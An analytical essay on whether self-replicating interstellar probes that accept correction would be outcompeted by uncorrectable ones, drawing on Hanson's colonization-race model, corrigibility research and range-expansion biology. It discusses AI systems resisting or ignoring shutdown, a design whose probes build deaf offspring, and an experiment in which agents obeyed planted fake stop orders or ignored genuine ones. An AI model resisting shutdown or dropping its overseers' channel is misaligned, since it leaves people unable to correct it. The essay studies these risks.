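# Selection for fast-expanding probes in a race to colonize the stars

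## Self-replicating probes and the problem of correcting them

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds industry there from local material and launches copies of itself toward further stars. Nobody has built one. Engineers and astronomers have discussed the idea for almost half a century, mostly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of alien visitors when the galaxy is old enough for them to have crossed it many times. The idea also bears on our own future, since humans might one day launch such probes.

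Suppose two fleets of such probes leave the same region of space at about the same time. Probes in the first fleet report home and change what they are doing when new orders come, while probes in the second keep the goals they left with and take no orders. The star systems ahead are empty and unowned, and no court or navy can hold one for an absent claimant. If the second fleet takes most of these systems, the people who kept their probes correctable will end up with little territory, and the rest will belong to machines that nobody can stop or redirect, whatever they do with it.

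### How a probe reproduces

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could copy itself. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, the physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that any species interested in the stars would eventually send such machines there, and he named them von Neumann probes. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes von Neumann's simplest scheme as a box of 80 by 400 cells that does the building and a tail of 150,000 cells that holds the instructions. The box follows the instructions to build a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy to the new box. The offspring therefore inherits everything in the instructions, which in a probe would include any rule about listening to messages from home.

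Freitas then sketched a craft, REPRO, modeled on a British design study for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. Fully fueled, REPRO has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel. It accelerates for 4 years to 12% of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for about 4. It then sets down a 443-tonne package, the seed, on a small moon of a gas giant. The seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory, which then builds one new REPRO every 500 years and fuels it from the gas giant's atmosphere. Flight thus takes about 51 years of a cycle of roughly 1,000. Freitas meant only to show that such a probe is plausible, not to provide a blueprint. A lighter seed or a faster factory would greatly change how much of the cycle goes to flying and how much to building.

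*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes the cycle without engineering detail. Its model of a colonization race supplies much of the theory on this subject. In the model, useful matter and energy lie in oases, such as stars or comets, separated by near-empty desert. A seed, which might be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship, lands at an oasis and turns raw matter into mines, factories and generators, which build more of the same. When growth slows, the colony launches new seeds. Most fail on the way, and the risk rises with distance, so the fastest way to go very far is to stop often and rebuild. One generation runs from a probe's landing at an oasis to the landing of its offspring at the next.

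Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the mission itself bears the cost of replication after the first generation, and cites older estimates that probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, similarly argues that later generations cost the sender nothing and that the spread continues for as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) is more doubtful, because spreading widely may be about as hard for probes as for a biological species. If Wiley and Ellery are right about the economics, though, the sender cannot stop later generations by cutting off their funding.

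### Two hundred years for an answer

No signal travels faster than light, so a probe at a star 100 light-years from home would wait at least 200 years for a reply after reporting a problem. A REPRO seed would still be building its factory when the reply arrived, but a faster design might have used up the star system and moved on.

The delay grows when the answer has to reach the leading edge, the outermost part of the colonized region, because the edge moves while the messages are in flight. Let the edge advance at a fraction β of the speed of light, and let a probe there send a question from D light-years out. Home receives it after D years, by which time the edge stands at D(1 + β). The answer gains on the edge at only 1 − β light-years per year, so the whole exchange takes

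D + D(1 + β)/(1 − β) = 2D/(1 − β) years.

If D is 100 light-years and the edge moves at half the speed of light, the answer catches up with the edge after 400 years, 300 light-years from home. At REPRO's pace of about six light-years in a thousand years, the edge's motion adds only about one year to the 200-year round trip.

A probe could instead take orders from a nearer colony. One five light-years behind it could answer in about ten years. But this requires trusting the colony, which in this example is 95 light-years from home and is itself hard to correct.

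Force does little to help home correct distant probes. Hanson argues that once technology has leveled off and is about equal everywhere, those who fall behind a fast frontier lose their influence over it, because colonists at the edge can dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably, and threats and rewards from the center stop working. The changes home can still make at the frontier depend mainly on how it built the probes.

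### What counts as corrigible

A self-replicating probe needs a capable AI to work at all, as Ellery notes, and its builders have to constrain that AI so that it does no harm. Researchers in AI safety use the word corrigibility for an AI's readiness to let people correct it. The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set four conditions:

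- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it while it modifies itself or creates other systems, which means that it builds only corrigible successors.

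The fourth condition matters most for a craft whose main business is building successors.

Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly. He wants an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system and fix it if they did not. It also keeps them informed, helps them clarify their preferences, and helps them acquire resources and stay in control of them. He thinks this is a broad target, because a system with roughly the right disposition can tell that its overseer would want the remaining errors removed, and so it works to remove them. However, he assumes that the overseer is nearby and that the AI acts on what the overseer wants in the short term. A distant probe would have to predict what people at home want now, because what they wanted in the short term a hundred years ago is a poor guide. Christiano would presumably answer that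 some predictions are easy, because a probe does not need a very accurate model of people to know that they want the off switch to work.

Accepting correction demands less of a probe than seeking it. A probe that accepts correction keeps its receiver on and obeys the instructions it receives, but it can keep mining and launching in the meantime. A probe that seeks correction also reports on itself, repairs its antenna, and asks before taking an irreversible step. If it waits for the answer, it falls behind probes that keep expanding.

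Soares and colleagues analyze a design that shows how far apart the two dispositions can lie. Give an agent an ordinary goal, which it scores by a utility function U_N, and a shutdown goal, which it scores by U_S. If no shutdown order comes, the agent's score is U_N. If an order comes, its score is U_S + f, where f compensates it for being stopped. For every action a that the agent might take beforehand,

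f(a) = E[U_N | no order; a] − E[U_S | order; a],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent now expects the same score whether or not the order comes. It will spend nothing to block the order, and it shuts down when the order arrives. But it will also spend nothing to keep such orders effective. Imagine a probe of this design that can save a little mass by leaving the receiver off its offspring. The saving raises U_N slightly. The damage to U_S may be enormous, yet f rises by enough to cancel it, so the probe leaves the receiver off. It has obeyed every order that reached it, and its descendants are deaf.

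Sharing the designers' values is not the same as having either disposition. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives an example of obedience without shared values, in which his dog picks up something on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Conversely, a benevolent probe could ignore an order to stop because it expects to do more good by continuing. Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley under which any agent will act to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with its own shutdown button, so it might not apply to an agent that minded the tampering. Thorstad also doubts that existing arguments and experiments show that shutdown is hard to ensure where failure would be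 catastrophic.

Christiano states a weaker form of the worry that still applies to probes. If an agent accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference between their values makes them adversaries. A probe with a slightly mistaken idea of a good galaxy then has a reason to ignore the message that would correct it.

Corrigibility does not make a probe good, either. A corrigible probe that answers to a tyrant does what the tyrant wants and accepts the tyrant's later changes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive agent, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. This distinction leaves open who deserves authority over the probe, and engineering the probe cannot settle that question.

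Obeying every order would be dangerous for a probe that gets its orders by radio, since rivals can transmit too. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) planted unauthorized stop orders in files that AI agents read during computer tasks, and gave the agents no way to check the sender. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 orders. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none, but it also failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine stop orders on the same set of tasks. When the experimenters added a signature that agents could verify, Qwen's failure rate on genuine orders fell to 11.7%.

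Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests with verifiable orders and found that seven current AI models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. Some carried on after confirming that the order was genuine. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offer designs meant to make agents corrigible by construction, and Nayebi claims guarantees that extend to agents that spawn other agents. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that no technical solution has been demonstrated for AI that could overcome its constraints if it chose to.

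### What selection requires

Suppose the first fleet's builders succeed in making their probes corrigible. Whether those probes keep their share of the frontier then depends on selection, in the biological sense. For selection to occur, probes must vary in their behavior, offspring must inherit those differences, and some of the inherited differences must make a lineage spread faster or slower than its neighbors.

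Hanson lists slightly different conditions: enough variety among colonists, enough stability of character from one generation to the next, and enough generations for small advantages to add up. He assumes that different strategies will produce different rates of expansion.

Selection can favor fast-expanding probes even if none of them wants to win the race. The inherited trait can be as simple as launching a fixed number of years after landing, or building seeds that fly at a certain speed. Hanson allows that a colonist "might be happy to lose such a race" because it thinks winning would take too much sacrifice. Even so, most colonists far enough out will descend from lineages that left sooner or flew faster, because those lineages got there first. Colonists that do want to win, and calculate how to, would speed the process up.

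The two fleets differ from launch, so selection between them can begin without mutations. Ellery expects designers to prevent mutation with error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations. Error correction would stop a fleet from drifting, but it would also preserve the difference between a fleet that listens and one that does not, and selection would act on that difference. If only one fleet adopted a generation cap, that fleet would stop expanding first.

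That leaves differences in expansion, where selection acts on corrigibility only through its effect on speed. A lightweight receiver that never delays a launch might barely slow a fleet, while a rule to ask home before colonizing each new system would slow it a great deal. Corrigibility could even make a fleet faster, if home sent better engine designs along with its orders. Hanson's model excludes that possibility by assuming that technology has almost stopped improving and that everyone has nearly equal access to it.

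## Why the leading edge favors the fastest strategy

If selection acts on corrigibility only through speed, the outcome depends on how much a small loss of speed matters at the frontier. Hanson (1998) analyzed this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, using the economic model that his later chapter relies on. Earlier models of galactic settlement came from population biology and fixed the rules for when colonists emigrate. Hanson let colonists choose how long to stay at an oasis, how many seeds to launch, how sturdy to make them, and how far and fast to send them. He then asked which choices would remain at the leading edge after a very long race.

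*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) is a more recent example of the older kind of model. Every probe has the same top speed and range, every settled system launches probes at the same interval, and each probe heads for the empty system it can reach soonest. The model calculates how fast one design spreads, but it cannot show one design displacing another because every settled system uses the same design.

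### The premises

Hanson's argument needs five premises:

1. The first seed to land at an empty oasis keeps it. Nobody enforces claims to oases that nobody has reached.
2. Each colony decides for itself what to do.
3. Colonists differ in their strategies, and their offspring inherit the differences.
4. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology.
5. The race has lasted long enough for selection to finish its work at the edge, so that no lineage could pull ahead of the others and still keep up its numbers.

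For simplicity, he also assumes that oases are identical and evenly spread, that the space between them is equally dangerous everywhere, and that seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighboring oases.

### One survivor per colony

Take a colony that stays at its oasis for s years and then launches all its seeds at speed v toward oases x light-years ahead. One generation lasts

T = s + x/v

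years, so the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. (Hanson counts the time a seed needs for braking as part of s.) At launch the colony commands resources R, which grow with s. If each seed costs C, it can launch R/C of them. Many die on the way, from internal failures or from collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Let A be the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip, a number that rises with x. The growth per generation, meaning the number of surviving offspring per colony, is then

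G = R/(C · A).

At the leading edge almost every oasis ahead is empty, so a seed that survives the flight finds a place to land. Suppose that colonies there had two surviving offspring each. Their numbers would double every generation, and any of them could give up some of that growth for speed by launching a little sooner or aiming a little farther. Its descendants would pull ahead, and after a while they would be the leading edge and the others would not. Colonists can go on making this trade for as long as G is above 1. They cannot take it further, because a lineage with fewer than one survivor per colony dies out. The colonists at a stable edge are therefore those who

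maximize x/T subject to G ≥ 1,

and at the maximum G equals 1. A colony may launch ten seeds or ten trillion, but on average exactly one of them founds a new colony. More survivors would mean that the colony had resources left over that a rival was turning into speed.

### A worked example

The following illustrative numbers keep the arithmetic easy and do not estimate the performance of any real probe. Suppose a colony has resources R = (s/10)³ after s years, each seed requires C = 1 unit of resources, A = exp(0.5x) with x in light-years, and seeds fly at half the speed of light. Then about 39% of the surviving seeds die in each light-year, and a generation lasts T = s + 2x years.

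Setting G = 1 gives the longest hop that a colony can afford after s years:

x = 6 ln(s/10).

Since T/x = s/x + 2, the fastest lineage spends the fewest years on the ground per light-year gained. The ratio s/x is smallest when ln(s/10) = 1, so s = 10e, or about 27 years. The hop is then 6 light-years, the colony launches about 20 seeds, a generation lasts about 39 years, and the wave speed is about 0.153c. The table compares this stay with shorter and longer ones, each paired with the longest hop that still leaves one survivor.

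| Years at the oasis | Hop (light-years) | Seeds launched | Generation (years) | Wave speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 17 | 0.107c |
| 20 | 4.2 | 8 | 28 | 0.147c |
| 27.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 39 | 0.153c |
| 40 | 8.3 | 64 | 57 | 0.147c |
| 54.4 | 10.2 | 161 | 75 | 0.136c |

Colonists advance fastest when they stay 27 years before leaving. At that point, one more year on the ground adds 0.22 light-years of range, exactly the colony's average per year so far. An extra year adds more than the average before then and less afterwards. Colonists who stay twice as long advance at 0.136c, which is 11% slower, and after a thousand years they are 17 light-years behind, or nearly three hops. Those who leave after half the optimal time are 30% slower than the optimum, because they have so few seeds that they have to land again almost at once.

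The 11% figure applies only to colonists who use the extra growth to make longer hops. If they stay twice as long and still hop 6 light-years, the wave speed drops to 0.090c, a loss of 41%. Each colony then has eight surviving offspring, but the extra offspring give no advantage at the edge because faster lineages reach the empty oases first.

A young frontier also moves slightly slower than these figures, because its colonies must multiply to cover the surface of a growing sphere. At 100 light-years from home, that surface grows by about 12% with every hop, so G has to be about 1.12. The best stay is then about 28 years and the wave speed is 0.149c. Hanson's equation for the edge includes this correction, which shrinks as the sphere grows.

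In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) arrives at the same formula for the speed of the front, hop length divided by generation time, though he describes a peaceful survey of the galaxy. His probes fly at 0.01c, hop up to 100 light-years and need 1,000 years to build a factory and launch. A generation therefore takes 11,000 years, and the front moves at 10/11 of the speed of the probes. Doubling the time on the ground to 2,000 years would slow the front by only 8%. Time on the ground matters much less here than in Freitas's design, where it makes up most of the cycle, because Barlow's flights take ten times as long as his stops.

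Barlow's survey also differs greatly from the leading edge Hanson describes. Each of Barlow's factories could send out a thousand probes or more, and he sets the maximum hop so that over 90% of them arrive. A competitor could accept far more losses in order to make longer hops. This would move its front at most 10% faster than Barlow's figure, because the front cannot outrun the probes themselves. A larger gain would require faster probes.

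Barlow counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth, which puts neighboring stars about 6.5 light-years apart. The hop in the worked example is no longer than that, but Hanson's mathematics assumes hops much longer than the spacing between oases. The example fits his assumptions better if the oases are comets or other small bodies between the stars, which he allows in his later chapter.

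### Harder seeds, longer stays and a wildfire

Colonists at the edge will spend heavily on hardness, a seed's ability to survive the flight. If the risk is the same in every light-year, halving it reduces A, the number of seeds needed to get one through, to its square root. If a colonist needs a trillion ordinary seeds, a million seeds that face half the risk would do as well, and so would a thousand that face a quarter of it. The colonist could therefore spend up to a million times as much on each of the million. The effect is milder in the worked example, where 20 seeds that cost 1 each are worth about 4.5 seeds that are twice as hard and cost about 4.5 each.

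If the harder seeds took no more resources to build than ordinary ones, the hop would double to 12 light-years and the wave speed would rise to 0.234c. Doubling the colonies' growth rate instead would produce the same wave speed. Raising the flight speed from 0.5c to 0.9c, with no extra losses, would increase the wave speed to only 0.177c. Under these assumptions, colonists would improve their shielding and factories before their engines.

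Even colonists with the best strategy fall behind through bad luck, and they then find many of the oases ahead taken. Hanson derives that they adapt by staying longer before launching, launching more seeds, accepting poorer kinds of oasis and devoting more resources to finding out which oases are still free. If they cannot change the hardness of their seeds, they also send them more slowly. They stay longer because the best time to launch is when the colony's growth rate has fallen to the rate at which a landing loses value with delay. That rate is lower farther behind the edge, so a colony there can wait until its growth has slowed further. On average, each generation is more numerous than the one before and ends up farther behind the edge.

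The worked example describes only the edge. If the risk of death is exactly the same in every light-year, Hanson's equations imply that any seed in a crowded region should fly on and land later, and if all seeds did that, none would ever land. He calls this result nonsensical. The equations assume that colonists care only about average results and not about risk, which he concludes is a bad approximation in this case.

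Colonists in Hanson's traveling wave are also infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. They value a landing only by its distance from the edge, so a landing in ten thousand years counts as much as one today if both are equally close. In the worked example, a project that delays a lineage by a century must eventually put it 15.3 light-years farther out to break even. Hanson suggests that this might bear on research, which his model does not include. A fast lineage therefore need not be shortsighted, but its patience does not extend to anything that stays where it is, such as a city or a slow mine.

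That impatience limits what the wave consumes. Colonists will not stay where growth falls below a certain rate, so they use only the resources that let a seed grow quickly. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. A later mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1999), gives the example of seeds that grow faster on comets than on asteroids. The wave might then leave a star system with plenty of asteroids and hardly any comets. It would also leave most starlight and stellar mass unused if collecting them took too long to be worthwhile.

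Hanson built the model partly to explain why the sky looks unused. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, in which matter close to each star intercepted less than 1% of its light. In his model, a colonization wave might have passed through here long ago and left our system untouched. If one did, fast-growth resources should be scarcer nearby than we would expect from physics, some wreckage should remain, and a wall of fresh colonization should be visible at some distance. In 1998 he wrote that astronomers had neither seen these signs nor ruled them out. The sky would also look unused if no wave had ever started, so its appearance gives the model little support.

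### How well the premises hold

**Ownership by first arrival.** In 1998 Hanson ignored differences in the cost of defending an oasis. In 2008 he argued that a moderately developed oasis could defend itself for much less than an invader would have to spend. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reaches a similar conclusion about wars between galaxies. An attacker has to push mass across intergalactic space, and its ships become visible when they brake, while a defender needs only to nudge an incoming projectile off course. But Wiblin assumes the defenders are mature civilizations that have scattered their habitats and prepared for war. A seed that landed last year has done neither, and a rival arriving soon afterwards could fight it for the oasis. Such second arrivals should be rare at the leading edge. Where they were common, selection would favor the fastest seeds that could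 also hold on to an oasis.

A harder question is whether anyone could enforce claims to oases that nobody has reached. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on a mailing list in March 1998 that colonists in the same area could police one another. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, answered that respect for property could only slow colonization, so violators would get ahead, and that the effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

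In the worked example, suppose a patrol wants to gain one hop, 6 light-years, on violators who already travel at the fastest sustainable speed. To average 0.17c, it has to leave each oasis after about 23 years, which is too early to replace itself, and only about 0.63 seeds per colony survive. The chase lasts ten generations, so the patrol must start with about a hundred colonies for one to finish. If the violators lead by two hops, it must start with about ten thousand. These numbers assume that the patrol finds empty oases along the way, even though the violators have just been through.

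Dai also objected that if the colonists in a large region share an ancestor, they might respect one another's claims, leaving only the borders with other regions contested. Hanson replied that every region would still fear falling behind its neighbors. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Dai (1998) asked whether regions would feel that pressure anywhere except at their borders. He thought the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to build a model to find out.

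Geometry supports Hanson at the frontier. Suppose a slow region advances at speed u beside a fast one that advances at w. In t years, fast colonists starting at the border can travel a distance wt through empty space while the slow front advances ut, so they can spread sideways in front of the slow region at a speed of √(w² − u²). With w = 0.153c and u = 0.136c, that speed is about 0.07c. A slow region 140 light-years across, with fast neighbors on both sides, would lose its whole frontier in about a thousand years. Dai is right that the pressure begins at the borders, but those borders move inward along the slow region's front. The slow region keeps the oases it has already settled but has no new ones to expand into.

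The argument also holds when colonies cooperate. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson considers "threads", groups of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid aiming their seeds at the same oasis. This cooperation saves resources, and threads that do it well slowly take over more of the frontier. Competition is then between threads instead of individual colonies, and it still favors speed.

**Inherited differences.** Hanson's equations give everyone the same preferences because they describe the edge after selection has occurred. Selection requires inherited differences in those preferences beforehand. When a correspondent suggested that mutations would produce squatters who stayed behind the pioneers, Hanson found this plausible but said it was unclear how much such entities would mutate.

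Without mutation, selection can only favor the fastest of the strategies that the fleets set out with. If the colonies of one fleet always stay 40 years and those of the other always stay 54, the first fleet takes the leading edge at 0.147c, and its stays won't shorten toward 27 years unless some of its descendants change. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson mentions that even without a lucky mutation, one or two original colonists who calculate how to win could be enough, given many generations.

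Hanson defends the premise of finished technology as a limit that a civilization approaches once it knows the laws of physics well and has explored most possible designs. The premise would probably be false early in a race. In the worked example, a fleet that left a century late, with seeds twice as hard but built with the same resources, would average 0.234c. It would catch up with the first fleet about 290 years after the first launch, 44 light-years from home, if it found empty oases to refuel at on the way. As long as improvements of that size keep coming, the date and quality of a launch may matter more than the strategy the probes inherit.

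A fleet that launches first, or that flies fastest in its first century, does not necessarily win. Rivals may start with unequal resources. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) considers two groups of the same species racing for the universe and finds that, under transparency, the group with more resources completely preempts the other. It also finds that expanding slowly nearby first, then spending the gains on fast expansion far away, works well. Hanson's model similarly suggests that early colonists, if they behaved roughly like those at the edge, would not leave the Solar System in earnest until growth there had begun to slow.

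The race can last many generations only if each hop is short compared with the territory. Hanson therefore assumes in his 2008 chapter that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg challenge that assumption in *Eternity in six hours*, arguing that a civilization spread over many stars could relatively easily launch a colonization project for the entire reachable universe, meaning every galaxy that a craft could still reach despite cosmic expansion. If a civilization could send seeds straight from home to their final destinations, there would be few or no intermediate generations. The senders' first decisions would then determine who got what, and selection along the way would have little effect.

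Which picture is right depends mostly on the fraction of seeds lost per light-year. At the rate in the worked example, a direct flight of 100 light-years would need about 5 × 10²¹ seeds for one to arrive, so colonists would have to stop and rebuild. Barlow's probes have a 90% chance of surviving the same distance. If their risk is constant, three would be enough for a flight of 1,000 light-years, and about 38,000 for one of 10,000. A lineage with such seeds could cross the galaxy in a small number of flights. Nobody has yet sent a craft to another star, so both loss rates are guesses.

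### Hanson's own odds, and what he left out

In 2008 Hanson estimated that there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He gives no calculation behind these numbers. He thought the analysis would be useful even if the assumptions failed badly, as a simple baseline for comparing other futures. The estimate covers all his assumptions together, including that colonists go a million years without meeting aliens who get in the way and that there is no gain from developing neighboring oases together. Selection for speed between two fleets could occur even if some of these assumptions failed, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance that fast probes would outrun slow ones. No better number for that chance is available.

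The 1998 paper ends with a list of what its model omits. The model has no property rights or other coordination among colonies. Hanson told Dai that he left out property rights because, without them, selection alone determines how colonists behave. With them, behavior would depend on what the colonists value, which he did not know how to predict. The model also treats attitudes to risk crudely. A colonist with many scattered seeds can ignore the danger to any one of them, but not a danger that threatens a whole region, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilization's wave. The model also leaves out changes in the preferences of colonists who have fallen behind, and technological progress at the start of the race.

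It also barely accounts for uneven space. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson expects a wave to slow at the edge of a galaxy, where oases thin out faster than the dangers do. He expects colonists to stay longer beforehand to build up reserves.

He thinks the most serious omission is slower waves of colonists who want different things. They could arrive after the fastest colonists had moved on and live on resources that grew too slowly to interest the first wave. By 1999 he accepted that there might be a third and a fourth wave as well. He argues that predictions can reasonably ignore a second wave from the same origin if it travels at well under 79% of the first wave's speed, because it then reaches less than half the volume. The slow colonists in the worked example travel at 89% of the leading speed, so they would reach about 70% of the volume that the leaders had crossed. They would fall behind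 the leading edge but might still settle most of the territory behind it, unless some of the leaders' descendants had stayed to defend what was left.

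## How many generations and copying errors selection needs

Colonists who advance at 89% of the leading speed still find empty oases for several generations, because their faster neighbors are at first only slightly ahead. How soon they stop finding them depends on the difference in speed and the length of a hop.

Let the slower of two lineages fall short of the faster one's speed by a fraction e. When the faster lineage has traveled a distance D, the slower one has traveled D(1 − e), so the gap between them is eD. The gap reaches one hop of length x when

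D = x/e.

The faster lineage covers x in each generation, so it needs 1/e generations to cover D, whatever the length of a hop. In the worked example, e is 11% and x is 6 light-years, so D is about 54 light-years, which takes nine generations, or about 350 years. With an advantage of 1%, the same lead would take 100 generations and 600 light-years, and with 0.1% it would take 1,000 generations and 6,000 light-years.

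One hop is only a rough threshold. Under Hanson's premises, a seed that lands a day before its rival keeps the oasis, so smaller leads also matter. But luck can hide a small advantage for a long time. Suppose chance moves each lineage about 0.3 hops forward or back in every generation, and the faster of two lineages gains an average of e hops per generation on the other. After n generations, luck will typically have separated them by 0.3√(2n) hops, and the speed advantage will have added en hops. The advantage outgrows the luck after about 0.18/e² generations, which is about 15 generations for an 11% advantage (e = 0.11) and 1,800 for a 1% advantage. A fleet with a broad front needs fewer generations, because luck averages out over its many lineages.

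### Toads, plants and beetles

Living things that spread into empty territory sort themselves by speed. In each generation the fastest travelers end up together at the front, where they mate with one another and their offspring find food and few competitors. Biologists call this spatial sorting. *The Rate of Beneficial Mutations Surfing on the Wave* explains that the few pioneers at the tip matter so much for later generations because only they have access to empty space, and some of their offspring stay near the tip by chance.

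Cane toads are the best-known wild case. They have been spreading across tropical Australia since people released them in northeastern Queensland in 1935. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the front sped up from about 15 to about 60 kilometers a year over 80 years. Toads at the front move more than 200 meters a night on average, compared with less than 10 in long-settled areas. Young toads raised under identical conditions inherited their parents' pace, so better terrain in the west cannot explain the whole difference.

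The same pattern could have arisen if the toads left behind had slowed down, but *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* concludes that the toads at the front changed, because toads in the species' native range and in Hawaii are also fairly sedentary. Their speed has left many of the toads at the front with spinal arthritis. Earlier work had linked longer hind legs to faster toads, yet Hudson and colleagues measured one hind-leg bone as 12.5% shorter at the front than in Queensland. *It is lonely at the front* reconciles these findings by reporting that legs grew shorter over most of the invasion and then longer again in the vanguard. The front kept accelerating while the trend in leg length reversed, so even if we can predict that selection will favor speed, we cannot predict from that alone which design will win.

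The toad invasion of Australia happened only once and had no control. *A Toad More Traveled* (Urban, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) describes its dynamics as heterogeneous, and some of the acceleration may come from the land the toads crossed. Three laboratory experiments address this problem by comparing populations that could sort themselves with populations that could not.

In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes* (2016), Williams, Kendall and Levine sowed 14 genotypes of thale cress in equal shares at one end of rows of pots. In the evolving rows, the plants' own seeds formed the next generation. In the control rows, the experimenters replaced each new seedling with a random one from the original stock. This left population growth unchanged but kept fast-spreading genotypes from gathering at the front.

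In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) ran 18 invasions of bean beetles, each starting with 50 beetles at one end of a line of connected dishes. In nine of them, they pooled all the beetles after every round of movement and put them back at random, keeping the number and sex ratio in each dish the same. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017) shuffled flour beetles in much the same way, using 60 experimental landscapes.

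| Organism | Generations | Gain from evolution | Variation among replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thale cress | 6 | 11% farther on continuous ground, three times as far across the widest gaps | Smaller with evolution |
| Bean beetles | 10 | 8.9% farther | Variance 41 times as large with evolution |
| Flour beetles | 8 | 6% faster | Variance almost doubled with evolution |

The gains on continuous ground are modest, and the plants' 11% just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A lead of 8.9% after ten generations is slightly less than the distance covered in one generation. But the beetles had to evolve their advantage as they spread, whereas a fleet with a faster design would have it from the first landing.

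The widest gaps between pots were 12 times the average distance a seed travels, which resembles the space between stars more than continuous ground does. As the gaps widened from 4 to 12 times that distance, control populations spread more slowly, but evolving populations did not. Williams and colleagues found about the same amount of genetic change in all landscapes, but in the patchier ones the plants evolved to grow taller and throw their seeds farther. They think evolving to compete better also helped, because plants crowd the edge of a gap before a seed gets across. Selection should favor longer hops in probes too, but perhaps not better competitors, because colonies at Hanson's leading edge leave one survivor each and never get crowded.

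### Luck and harmful mutations at the front

The two slowest bean beetle invasions were among those in which the beetles could sort themselves, and in some of those invasions the beetles evolved to travel less far. Ochocki and Miller suspect gene surfing, because a new patch at the front often had only one or two founders, whose genes, good or bad, passed to everyone who spread from there. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found that flour beetles at the front traveled farther, but their numbers grew about 10% more slowly than those of the shuffled populations. They attribute the slower growth to harmful mutations that had surfed along with the front. *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase*, which also followed flour beetles through 60 landscapes, reports that evolution became less predictable once the beetles were spreading.

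Harmful mutations can also build up over longer periods. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* notes that experiments have confirmed this buildup in spreading *E. coli*, though there is also evidence that spreading populations evolve to expand faster. In the simulations of *Mutation load dynamics during environmentally-driven range shifts*, populations purged much of the damage once the expansion stopped. Probes that copied themselves perfectly could not recover this way, because recovery requires better variants to arise or come from elsewhere.

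In the worked example, a single seed founds each colony, which is the most favorable case for surfing. If the first seed sent toward some part of the sky has a broken receiver and copies the fault to its offspring, all the colonies in that direction may be unable to receive signals, even though the fault has not made them faster. Chance could equally put a corrigible lineage in front.

Self-copying probes are clones, and in this respect they resemble the plants more than the beetles. Thale cress mostly fertilizes itself, so each genotype breeds almost like a clone. Ochocki and Miller suggest that the fastest clone takes over the front, which would explain why the evolving plants varied less between replicates. But on continuous ground, Williams and colleagues saw signs that genotypes that got ahead early by luck stayed ahead.

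The percentages in the table do not apply to probes, because they depend on how much the founders varied. Ochocki and Miller crossed beetles from ten inbred lines that came from different parts of the world, to get plenty of variation. If a manufacturer builds a million identical probes, selection has no variation to act on within that fleet.

### From seventeen thousand generations to two

The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. A lineage that hops 6 light-years at a time needs about 17,000 generations to cross it. The crossing takes about 650,000 years at the wave speed in the worked example. Longer hops mean fewer generations, so selection requires a larger advantage.

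| Hop | Generations across the galaxy | Smallest advantage that gains one hop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 light-years (worked example) | 17,000 | 0.006% |
| 100 light-years (Barlow's longest) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 light-years | 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 light-years | 10 | 10% |

These thresholds don't account for chance. If chance is as strong as in the calculation above, the smallest advantage that would show between single lineages after 17,000 generations is about 0.3%, 50 times the figure in the first row.

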